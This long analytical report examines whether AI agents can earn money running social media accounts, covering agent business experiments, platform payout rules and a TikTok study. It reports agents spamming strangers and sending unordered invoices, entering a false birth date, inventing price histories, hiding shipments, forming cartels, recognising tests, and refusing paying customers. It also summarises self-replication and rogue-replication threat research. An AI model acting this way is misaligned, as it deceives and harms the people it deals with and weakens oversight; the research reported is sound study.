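Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a person can use either software connection, and that an agent working through a browser would be counted among the 204. The 99 is therefore not a count of agents hiring people. They do find signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, though a person with a short script could do the same. Another system paid people to phone organisations and report back, and one of the addresses it gave for results points to the worker's own computer. Mehta and Deshkumar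 treat this as a sign of a closed automated loop, but it looks more like an error that nobody had checked for, because a report sent to that address would never reach the system.

The study classed only five tasks as social media manipulation. Three came from an MCP account running follow-and-comment giveaways, and the category's largest campaign offered 500 places at $1 each. These tasks bought the appearance of an audience, and none involved hiring a person to hold an account or collect its income. Eight tasks in another category offered to pay people to create accounts, including one that offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. That is the study's closest example of an agent buying the legal step it can't perform, though the poster may well have been a person.

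It is also unclear how much of this work anyone paid for. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no hired worker on record. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for one task and sent a screenshot as proof, but never received acceptance or payment. The paper's totals also conflict. It gives 50,953 applications in one place and 29,953 in another, and it lists 35 abusive tasks in its categories but 51 in its test of screening rules. It also reports that 295 of the 303 tasks were at least partly filled, which can't be right when 168 were still open. The 295 are probably individual hires, about 2.4% of the places on offer.

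Even with a reliable marketplace for hiring people, an account would still depend on them. Whoever passes an identity check for an agent becomes the payee in the platform's records and can keep the money or report the account, which makes that person close to an operator.

### Where an account can be stopped

Apart from the operator, four kinds of company can interrupt an agent-run account, and each has different information about it.

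| Company | What it can do | What it can usually see | What it would need to find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Close the account or end its payments | Posts, logins and payout details | Whether the account breaks a rule |
| Payment service | Hold or refuse a payment | The payee's name and bank details | Which account earned the money, and whether the payee controls it |
| Model provider | Cut off the model | Prompts, replies and the paying customer | Where the replies end up |
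| Host | Switch off the server | The customer and the server's activity | Whether that server runs the agent |

None of them has to prove an agent is involved before acting. YouTube stopped Bernth's advertisements over a missing letter, and would stop an agent's under the same rule.

The effects of losing each service also differ. If a payment service withholds the money, the account stays online and the agent can keep posting while its reserves or its owner's card can cover the bills. Losing a model is often a temporary problem, since the operator can switch to another provider or run an openly available model. A provider may also have trouble identifying the agent if the agent buys access through an intermediary such as OpenRouter. If a host switches off the server, anyone with a backup and the passwords can restart the agent elsewhere.

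An outsider who objects to a post usually knows only the account's name. The platform is the only company that can connect that name to a login or a payee, so a complaint normally has to start there.

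## What tests of agents have found

Researchers have repeatedly given AI agents real money and told them to make more, but the agents have usually lost some of it. They can open a shop, buy advertising and keep working for days or months, but they have great trouble finding customers. None of these tests followed a social media account from its first post to its first payment from a platform, so the evidence on agent-run accounts is indirect.

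### Four radio stations

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts agents in charge of real and simulated businesses, ran the test closest to a social media account. It gave four models a radio station each. According to Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 ran a station called Thinking Frequencies. GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran the other three. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, all four started with the same prompt and $20. They controlled the songs, programming, finances and contact with listeners, and they had to find their own sponsors.

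Barrett Media (2026) reported that four stations, each run by an AI model, took in only a few hundred dollars between them in about six months. If the total was $400, each station earned about $17 a month before the cost of running its model. Gemini found the only real sponsor, who paid $45. Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air. None of the four models could keep its station's programming consistent.

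The Decoder emphasises how different the four personalities were despite identical starting conditions. But each model ran only one station, so the differences may be due as much to chance as to the models. For example, an agent that happens to play a protest song and makes a note of it will read that note later and may play another.

Unlike social media, radio also has no recommendation feed to bring a station new listeners and no programme that pays it for the listeners it has. An agent whose YouTube channel qualifies for advertising income doesn't have to persuade a sponsor. The stations' low sales are therefore weak evidence of what an agent could earn from an audience it already had, though they do suggest that sponsorship would be a poor fallback for an account that a payment programme rejects.

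### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In late November 2026 Andon Labs let agents choose their own businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of 15 of these businesses, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, an account with the payment company Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could start other agents to help them, but could not send unsolicited messages to strangers. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

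All 15 businesses lost money. The last column below shows each model's revenue divided by its total spending (revenue plus losses). The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Revenue per dollar spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | 0 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | 41 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | 9 cents |

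GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average profit of the three models because it spent the least. It applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. An agent that did nothing would have ranked above all three, so average profit is a poor way to rank them over three days.

Claude Fable 5.2 earned $316 from energy-code reports that builders need for permits and $338 from printed funeral programmes. About 1.7% of clicks on its ads led to a purchase. Faisal compares this with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people, but the comparison is probably unfair because many of those businesses will have had years to improve their pages. A better comparison would give people the same $1,000 and 77 hours, and many of them would also lose money.

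All 12 sales came through Google Ads. No agent made a sale to an audience it had attracted for free, which is the main thing a social media account has to do, though three days was hardly long enough to try.

The agents had some human support. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that GPT-6.2 Astra requested it 21 times and that Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks the other models passed to a person. Some difficulties arose when the agents signed up for services. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms on behalf of a business. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do because it would be "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon would be the most convenient of the three for an owner who wants to be left alone, but it would also put the account at the greatest risk, since TikTok, for example, requires account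 holders to give accurate details.

### Seven agents with fewer rules

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) shows what agents may do when nobody forbids unsolicited messages. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a bank account, a Stripe account, an email address and an unlocked Mac mini. It prompted them to make as much money as they could and gave them 72 hours.

The agents earned nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their paid advertisements appeared 76 times in total, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the test, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

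Two agents resorted to spam. Qwen 3.8, a model from Alibaba, set up a service that checked public software projects for a fee. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email providers blocked it. It then used Stripe, which delivers invoices by email, to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. In its logged reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate sales technique. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and offered to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it also sent invoices, though it billed only $81.

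Staff at Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices. If no one had been watching, the messages would presumably have continued until Stripe or another company closed the accounts. An agent that took the same approach on social media might send hundreds of unwanted comments or private messages, and the platform could close the account before its owner looked at it.

Qwen, the agent that billed strangers, also did some normal marketing. A developer recommended its service on X in exchange for a free check of his project.

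Running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent, which was more than each agent had to invest. Much of that went on browsing, emailing and building websites. The agents spent only $360 of their combined $2,100. An account that posts once a day would need far fewer model calls, but its income would have to cover their cost from the start.

### Vending machines

Agents do much better in a simulated business where the customers come to them. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the machine's spot, and the run ends early if it misses that fee more than ten days in a row. The software calculates sales from the price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers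 overcharge or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

Each score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs. The scores below come from the company's leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
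| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but the margin of error on its score is over $2,000. The lead of the two GPT-6 models is more convincing. GPT-6 Sol also won three of four games against Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, in which all three ran competing machines at the same location.

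Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model makes about a quarter of that. The estimate is a high standard, and a machine can be profitable without reaching it. The record has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but a few months of faster progress would shorten that forecast a lot.

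A high score on the simulated Vending-Bench 2 doesn't guarantee real sales. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on the simulation. Yet it made 11 of the 12 sales in the test of 15 real businesses. GPT-6 Astra leads the simulation, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing to real customers. Five businesses per model are too few to establish a reversal, though one is plausible because the two tasks differ. A vending machine has passers-by, so the agent mainly has to buy cheaply and stay organised. An agent running a social media account can make another post for very little money, but has no guarantee that anyone will watch it.

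Claude Fable 5.2 may also have done badly because it recognised the test. It recalled details of the research paper behind the benchmark, including how the software computes demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the designers had planned for bankrupt suppliers and difficult customers. Nobody ran the same model without that knowledge, so it isn't clear how much money the suspicion cost.

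The simulation also shows how agents treat the people they deal with. In the September runs, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of an internal business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sometimes justified its conduct by saying that the customers weren't real, but the software developers who received invoices from Qwen 3.8 were real. An agent that earns money from an audience would have similar incentives to deceive people, for example by hiding that a post is an advertisement or by buying fake followers.

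### Real shops

With Project Vend, Anthropic ran a vending machine test in its own office. In the first phase, in 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop there for about a month and lost money. According to Anthropic's report on the second phase, which used a newer model, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

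Other early shops had the same weakness. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) acknowledges that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. In one conversation, a customer persuaded an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to sell credit for future purchases at its Happy Hour discount, which amounted to borrowing money on terrible terms. The same customer had asked it to print a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and the agent seemed to prioritize raising those scores over making money. A commenter on a social media account could try the same trick in public, where others could copy it.

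Newer models have done better at running vending machines. According to Andon Labs' history of its own projects, summarised in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the best models could run a real machine at a profit by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the company gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to run. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and the human staff's wages.

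The profitable vending machines are the best evidence that an agent can run a small real business at a profit. They are better evidence about pricing and stock control than about attracting an audience, since they stood where people already walked past. Somebody also had to put the cans in them.

### Safety evaluations

Safety researchers test some of the same abilities because an agent that can earn money and open accounts may be hard to shut down. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, is the most detailed set of such tests. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), starting the copy on another computer, and keeping it running. The first part is the most relevant to social media because it includes getting money and passing identity checks.

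The strongest model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so for 9 of the 20 groups. Models could rent servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled with identity checks. Those models are now old, and their successors may well be better at passing identity checks by deception, perhaps with a forged document. But an agent that got paid that way would be committing fraud and could lose the money once someone noticed.

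METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, has studied a related danger, in which agents escape human control, earn money and buy computing power to run more copies of themselves. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Its main example of income was email fraud against companies. If agents took 5% of that business, they would collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The paper considered what might become possible and did not test an agent's earnings. People with no interest in social media worry about self-sovereign agents, which pay their own way, because fraud may earn such agents more than an honest audience would.

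METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. A long time horizon is a sign that an agent can keep an account running without losing track of its work, but it doesn't show whether people will enjoy the posts.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to that question. It tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, including video, animation and design work, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That score is out of date, and requiring each piece to satisfy a client is also stricter than an account needs, because an account can publish twenty mediocre videos and make its money from the one that spreads.

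The AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, has had agents work towards goals such as selling merchandise and raising money for charity. The agents raised about $2,000 in their first campaign, in 2025. However, the public could watch them live and talk to them, so some donors probably gave because the experiment was entertaining, an attraction that an ordinary account wouldn't have.

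### People who report on their own agents

Individuals have also published results from their own agents, including results from posting on real social media. *What I Learned Running an Autonomous AI Business for 7 Days* covers a week on a Mac Mini in Denver. The narrator claims there was no human in the loop, though a person must at least have supplied the computer. The agent wrote 7 posts and 45 replies and put 5 products up for sale. It gained one newsletter subscriber, no followers and no revenue.

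Another experimenter's agent posted on YouTube for 55 days and got about 8,600 views and 4 subscribers. At that rate it would need about 38 years to reach the 1,000 subscribers that YouTube's payment programme requires. An agent called Larry has attracted more attention, but a person helped briefly with each of its posts, and even brief help matters if the person uses it to reject a bad post.

*Case File #0781*, an anonymous report, describes a bigger attempt in which 14 specialised agents went through 781 work cycles. They made at least 13 products and tried at least 13 ways of reaching customers, but gained no revenue or users. The report blames identity checks, phone verification and bot detection. This fits what platforms require of account holders, but at least one of the report's examples is wrong. It says agents can't use Google's Search Console, a tool for website owners, because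 they can't prove ownership. But Google accepts a file or a record placed on the website as proof, and an agent that built the site could add either. Lack of demand for the products may have been a bigger problem than the checks.

Selection bias makes all these reports hard to interpret, because people choose which results to publish. Someone who sells a course or a piece of software has a reason to publicise an agent that makes money and keep quiet about ten that didn't. The bias can also favour failures, because candid accounts of them attract readers, and a person whose agent makes steady money on an obscure topic has good reason not to tell competitors how. Most people whose agents make no progress in a fortnight probably never write about it. The published cases therefore can't show what share of agents succeed.

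The reports also lack a control, meaning a comparable account without the agent. Many people who start a YouTube channel do no better than four subscribers in 55 days, so that result doesn't show that using AI was the problem. An account's success would be just as hard to attribute to the agent, since a video can spread because of its topic or because the platform happened to test it on the right viewers. The experiments by companies also lack a control, since none of them gave people the same budget and amount of time.

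### A test that would answer the question

An adequate test would run many accounts for at least a year, because an account needs time to find an audience, qualify for a payment programme and pass the review and identity checks.

Researchers could recruit 420 adults who each want to start one account and can pass the identity checks themselves. A computer would then assign them at random to three equal groups:

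| Group | Who decides the content | What the volunteer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | An AI agent that reads the statistics and changes its plans | Identity checks and tax forms only |
| Script | A fixed program that uses the same models but never sees the statistics | Identity checks and tax forms only |
| Person | The volunteer, using the same models | Everything, for up to five hours a week |

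The script group would show whether the agent's decisions increase earnings. If scripted accounts earned as much as the agent's, a scheduler could replace the agent for less money. The third group would show whether poor results come from the agent or from the difficulty of starting any new account.

The number of accounts matters because most new accounts stay small. Suppose 15% of agent-run accounts could make a profit. If researchers tested only four, as in the radio experiment, all four would still fail about half the time. To compare two groups, researchers can estimate the number of accounts needed in each one:

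n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of accounts that make a profit in the two groups. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If 15% of one group and 5% of the other make a profit, n is about 137, so a group of 140 is just large enough.

Each account would get $1,000 to cover models, tools and any advertising, so the budgets would total $420,000. That is a large sum for a university but a small one for a platform or an AI company. Once an account had spent its money, it could continue only on what it earned.

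Volunteers in the first two groups would log every intervention, with the time it took, the reason, and whether it changed a post. Identity checks would be recorded separately from repairs and editorial advice, because an owner completes them only once or twice but may have to make repairs or give advice every day. If a volunteer broke the rules and started writing captions, the account would stay in its original group for the main analysis, because excluding it could remove the accounts that needed the most help. If the researchers had to stop an agent sending spam, they would count that account as a failure.

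An independent auditor would check income against platform payout statements and bank records. Payments from the volunteer, the researchers, their friends or the agent itself wouldn't count. The auditor would keep the list of accounts secret until the test ended, since curious viewers could inflate the results. The accounts could still carry any AI-content labels the platform requires.

The researchers should report both the average and the median profit. If one account in a group of 140 made $200,000 and the other 139 each lost their $1,000 budget, the average would be a profit of about $436, while the median would be a loss of $1,000. A company that owned all 140 accounts would make a profit overall, but almost everyone with a single account would lose the whole budget. The report should also give profits with and without deducting a wage for the volunteers' time, because an account that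 earns $50 a month but takes ten hours of repairs provides little passive income.

The hardest part would be getting a platform to cooperate. If 280 software-run accounts opened in the same week with similar posts, the platform might treat them as one network and remove them all. To avoid this, the researchers could stagger the opening dates and assign topics at random. They could also ask permission, but a platform that knew which accounts were in the test could favour them or hold them back. As a reasonable compromise, the platform could approve the rules in advance while only the auditor held the list of accounts.

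## Whether one account can cover its costs

An account that makes cheap videos can cover its costs with a fairly modest audience, provided a platform agrees to pay it. Most accounts that post AI-made content don't meet the conditions for payment. The sums themselves are simple:

income = counted views ÷ 1,000 × payout rate + other sales

costs = content generation + model use + hosting

Counted views are the views that a payment programme pays for. Other sales include sponsorship, commissions and anything the account sells to its followers. Content generation is the bill for pictures, video clips and voices, and model use is the bill for the language model that plans and writes the posts. Income equals costs when:

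counted views = 1,000 × (costs − other sales) ÷ payout rate

The formula leaves out the owner's time, which can be the largest cost of a small account. Ten minutes of repairs a day come to five hours a month, or $100 at $20 an hour.

### What the platforms pay

| Platform | Audience needed to join | Views that count | Payout rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days | Views of original videos over a minute long that reach 1,000 views on the For You feed | About $0.40 to $1.00 per 1,000 |
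| YouTube | 1,000 subscribers, plus 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days | Views that bring in advertising or subscription income | A share of the income, with no fixed rate |
| X | 500 verified followers and 500,000 Home feed views by verified users in 90 days | One view per paying subscriber, in the Home feed | Unpublished |

TikTok still pays only for videos longer than a minute, according to The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026). Only personal accounts qualify, not business accounts, according to Metricool's *TikTok Creator Rewards Program*. The payout range comes from Armstrong's *How Much Does TikTok Pay Per View in 2026?* (2026), written for the music company Soundstripe. How much TikTok pays for a video depends on its originality, how long people watch it, how well it matches popular searches,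 its engagement, and how much advertising the account's audience watches.

TikTok pays for fewer views than a video's public count shows. Armstrong warns that a video with a million public views may have only 500,000 paid ones. The creator featured in Passionfruit's *How Much Did A Creator With 55,000 Followers Make In A Week* found a smaller gap, with total views 25% to 50% above paid views, so between a fifth and a third of the views earned nothing.

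YouTube says that from 1 February 2027 it will require new applicants to have 8,000 hours of viewing or 20 million Shorts views, double the present figures. The difficulty of reaching 8,000 hours depends heavily on the format. A channel needs 96,000 views if people watch for five minutes on average, but only about 1,330 if they fall asleep to six-hour videos that play to the end.

YouTube currently sets no minimum number of views for a channel in its partner programme to earn a share of income from Shorts, its short videos, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules* (2026). From February, a channel will earn that share only if it had 10 million Shorts views in the previous 90 days, or about 111,000 a day. A channel with 9 million would get nothing for its Shorts that month, however little they cost to make. A smaller channel can still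 sell memberships and take tips if it has 500 subscribers, three uploads in 90 days, and either 3,000 hours of viewing in a year or 3 million Shorts views in 90 days.

Small earnings may also take months to arrive. YouTube pays out once a balance reaches $100, which takes 200,000 views at 50 cents per 1,000 views. *YouTube tests reduced payment threshold for creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a trial of a $20 minimum.

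X replaced its payment programme in September 2026. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* requires a paid subscription and an identity check, and pays every two weeks once an account has earned $30. It excludes any post "created or posted using automated means". Read literally, this rule means an agent-run account would earn nothing from the programme. TikTok may be nearly as strict. Storrito's *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility* reports that the programme excludes fully AI-generated videos, but Storrito sells a scheduling tool and bases its reading partly on a vague phrase about "minimal original input". The calculations below therefore apply only to accounts that a platform has agreed to pay.

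### The break-even point for each format

Video is the most expensive thing an agent is likely to post. In a second study of Agentic AI Accounts, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) compared the prices of video generators. Among the models that produce sound, Alibaba's wan-2.5 cost $0.08 per second and Google's Veo 3 cost $0.40, so a 60-second video cost $4.80 or $24. At an illustrative payout rate of 50 cents per 1,000 counted views, the cheaper video breaks even at 9,600 counted views and the more expensive one at 48,000.

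These prices are from autumn 2025. If they have since halved, the break-even points have halved too, to 4,800 and 24,000. The payout rate matters about as much. At the 2025 price, the cheaper video breaks even at 4,800 to 12,000 counted views across Armstrong's range of TikTok payout rates. If only half of all views count, the video needs twice as many public views to break even.

Most generators make clips of 5 to 10 seconds, so a video that passes TikTok's one-minute mark needs several of them. Some accounts avoid writing a longer story by reusing material. Stanusch and colleagues found a video that shows a cat rescuing children from a hole, then repeats the 35-second plot in a second version. Generators often return more than one result for a prompt, so the second version may cost nothing extra.

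Still pictures and text are much cheaper. The last two rows below use invented but plausible prices of 50 cents for ten pictures with a synthetic voice and 2 cents for a short written post. The last column is based on 30 posts a month, plus $40 for the planning model and hosting.

| Format | Generation cost per post | Counted views to cover one post | Counted views per month to cover all costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
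| One-minute video at $0.40 per second | $24.00 | 48,000 | 1,520,000 |
| One-minute video at $0.08 per second | $4.80 | 9,600 | 368,000 |
| Narrated still pictures | $0.50 | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Text | $0.02 | 40 | 81,200 |

Generation makes up nearly the whole cost of an account that posts expensive video. For a text account it is about 1%, and the cost depends mainly on how often the agent runs and how much it reads before it posts. An agent that posts jokes and checks its comments every five minutes could easily cost more per month than one that posts illustrated stories and checks less often.

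The table makes it look easier than it is to cover costs with text and pictures, because programmes pay less for them or nothing. TikTok doesn't pay for photo posts, according to Storrito, so the agent has to turn its pictures into a video to get paid. FluxNote puts the effective rate under X's old programme at $8 to $12 per million views by verified users, or about one cent per 1,000. At that rate, a post that costs 2 cents needs 2,000 such views to break even, and the text account in the table needs about 4 million a month. FluxNote's figure rests on unnamed creators' reports and may well be too low.

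### 354 accounts on TikTok

It is harder to tell whether real accounts reach these numbers. The best data come from a December 2025 study by Stanusch and colleagues, but the researchers couldn't determine how many of the accounts had a person picking the videos.

To find the accounts, the team set up a TikTok profile in Italy and trained its feed. They opened a few dozen AI posts from accounts in their earlier study, then scrolled through the For You feed, watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. They did this for two hours on each of three days between 1 July and 4 August 2025. They then checked the accounts in the profile's watch history by hand and identified 383. They monitored 354 of these from 13 August to 13 September, using an automated browser to visit each profile daily. The other 29 dropped out because of deletions, new usernames or gaps in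 TikTok's data.

This method finds accounts that TikTok is already recommending. An account whose AI videos nobody watches would seldom appear in the feed, so the sample probably makes the business look better than it is.

Coverage of the study often wrongly presents its main figures as totals for a single month. The OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025), for example, says the posts got 4.5 billion views in one month. The confusion comes partly from AI Forensics. Its project page, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), mentions one month of analysis just before the totals, and the study's summary says all 43,798 posts were uploaded between 13 August and 13 September. But according to the results section, 43,798 is the number of posts the accounts had uploaded in total, including 9,898 in that month.

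The smaller number is the right one for the month. Only 205 accounts posted anything, 61 of them averaged more than one post a day, and 11 made more than 100 posts. Based on these counts and the study's totals for the ten busiest accounts, the accounts could have made at most about 11,300 posts.

The 4.5 billion views are almost certainly a lifetime total as well. The ten most-viewed accounts got 346 million views between them during the month, so the other 344 would have needed an average of 12 million each for the group to reach 4.5 billion. That is almost as many as the tenth-placed account's 14 million, and more than a third of the 354 accounts posted nothing all month.

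Lifetime views average about 103,000 per post, more than twice the break-even point for the more expensive one-minute video. But a few hits account for much of that average. The two most successful accounts got half of the top ten's views for the month. Among the ten accounts that posted most, average views per new post ranged from 774 to 70,474, and six averaged under 8,000. One account uploaded 187 posts, and only one of them passed 10,000 views.

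If those ten busy accounts had posted one-minute videos generated at the lower price, and half their views had counted towards payment, four of the accounts would have covered their generation costs. At the higher price, none would have. Their actual costs were probably much lower because most videos in the study ran for only 5 to 8 seconds, but TikTok's programme doesn't pay for videos that short.

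Posting more was a poor way to get more views. The correlation between an account's new posts and its views was only 0.20, and none of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed. Posting had a stronger correlation with gaining followers, at 0.57. A busy account may be building an audience that will earn it money later, or gaining followers may give an account more reason to keep posting. One account in the top ten got 19 million views in the month, though none of its listed videos had more than 10,000 views. Most likely, its older videos were still attracting viewers. If so, a popular video can keep earning money after the agent has paid for it.

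Few accounts met TikTok's conditions for payment:

| Condition | Accounts | Share of the 354 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10,000 followers | 129 | 36% |
| Also 100,000 views in 30 days | 89 | 25% |
| Also at least one video over a minute long | 62 | 18% |

The 62 accounts could have been paid, but the study doesn't show that any of them applied, were based in an eligible country, or received any money. It reports that 13% of videos were eligible for payment, but its summary applies this figure to posts by the 129 larger accounts, while its results section applies it to all the videos. If TikTok excludes fully AI-generated videos, the true share is lower.

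The team also estimated that the accounts had spent $8,100 to $25,800 on the 10,289 videos whose lengths were clear, or about $0.79 to $2.51 per video. Estimated spending per account ranged from $1 to $1,237. These estimates use the generators' prices and leave out discarded attempts, and some owners may have used free tools.

At the higher estimate of $2.51 each, all 43,798 posts would have cost about $110,000. Covering that at 50 cents per 1,000 counted views would have taken 220 million views, or 5% of the accounts' lifetime total. Production costs are therefore a minor obstacle for the group as a whole. The accounts mostly fail to earn because their videos are too short and their audiences too small to qualify.

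Some accounts sought other income. Thirty-eight advertised AI tools or courses in their profiles, and 12 of the 383 appeared to post sponsored content or advertisements. Two of these 12 had moved into health supplements, and both lost much of their audience afterward. Sponsored posts tended to come later in an account's life, perhaps because sponsors want accounts that already have followers. The study has no sales figures, so it is unknown whether any of these methods earned more than TikTok would have paid.

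### How long the accounts last

An account also needs to survive long enough to earn back what it spent before its first payment. During the month of monitoring, 32 of the 354 accounts, or 9%, were deleted or changed their names. If 9% disappeared every month, the share left after three months would be:

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.75

About 75% would last three months and 32% a year.

The 9% can't be read as the rate at which TikTok removes accounts, because the researchers couldn't tell removed accounts from ones that their owners had renamed or deleted. A renamed account keeps its followers and income, and an owner who deletes an account may just have lost interest. The researchers' counts are also hard to reconcile. They list 35 inaccessible accounts (26 deleted, seven whose posts had gone and two that had become private), and no combination of those groups gives 32.

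The rate of loss appears lower in a longer follow-up. By 13 November, 68 of the original 383 accounts were inaccessible, so 82% were still online after at least three months. That is a loss of about 6% a month, or less for accounts the team had found in early July.

The sample may understate the risk that an account is removed or loses its payments. It contains only accounts that lasted long enough to appear in a feed, so it misses any that TikTok removed within hours. An account can also stay online after losing its payments, and an outsider wouldn't notice. The risk may have grown since 2025, too. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that TikTok planned to test a system for detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine.

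The topic probably makes a large difference. An account called realscarytok, which posted invented news stories in the style of real broadcasters, had over 85 million views from 1,333 videos by mid-September 2025. It became inaccessible on 17 October, and Stanusch and colleagues assume that TikTok deleted it. If all those views had qualified for payment at 50 cents per 1,000, the account would have earned about $43,000 before then. An owner who expects to lose an account eventually may still find it worthwhile, especially if a replacement is cheap. The owner of realscarytok already had two other accounts.

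A more ordinary account also needs a larger audience if it might disappear early. The cheaper video account in the earlier table spends $184 a month, so if it takes three months to qualify for payment, it will have spent $552 by then. If 9% of accounts disappear each month, a new account can expect about 7.6 months of payments on average, allowing for the chance that it disappears before the first one. To recover that money, it needs a monthly profit of about $73 once payments begin, which raises the counted views it needs each month from 368,000 to 514,000. If only 5% of accounts disappear each month, the necessary profit falls to about $34.

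In the study, 32 accounts disappeared or changed names, while 123 stayed online but posted nothing new. Some owners of the inactive accounts may have been on holiday, but many had probably decided that the work wasn't worth it. An agent wouldn't stop posting out of boredom, which is an advantage if the account is close to breaking even. If the account is well short of that, the agent will keep losing money until somebody notices.

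### What people report earning

The best-documented success is that of Adavia Davis, who has staff and runs five active YouTube channels, including one that helps people fall asleep to six-hour history documentaries. Roytburg's *This 22-year-old college dropout* (2025) reports that Fortune reviewed screenshots of Davis's statistics and recent payout records from AdSense, which pointed to gross income of about $700,000 a year. This is stronger evidence than most such stories offer, but it is not an audit.

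Davis puts his costs at about $6,500 a month, mainly for small salaried teams, against monthly income of $40,000 to $60,000. His partner's software automates nearly every step of production, and Davis spends about two hours a day overseeing the business. He and his teams decide what the channels publish, and YouTube pays him. Fortune calls the business "near-autonomous", but it would belong among the assisted accounts.

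Davis's videos are cheap for their length. Six hours of footage at $0.08 per second would cost $1,728, but he says one of his documentaries can cost as little as $60, presumably because they rely on narration over still or simple images. His channels average about 2 million views a day, which implies income of about 96 cents per 1,000 views, so a $60 video needs roughly 62,500 views to cover its cost.

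Replacing his teams with an agent would save Davis at most $6,500 a month, or 11% to 16% of his income by his own figures. If the agent chose slightly worse topics and lost a fifth of the views, he would be worse off. The owner of a successful channel has little financial reason to replace the team. An agent makes more sense for a channel that earns too little to pay anyone.

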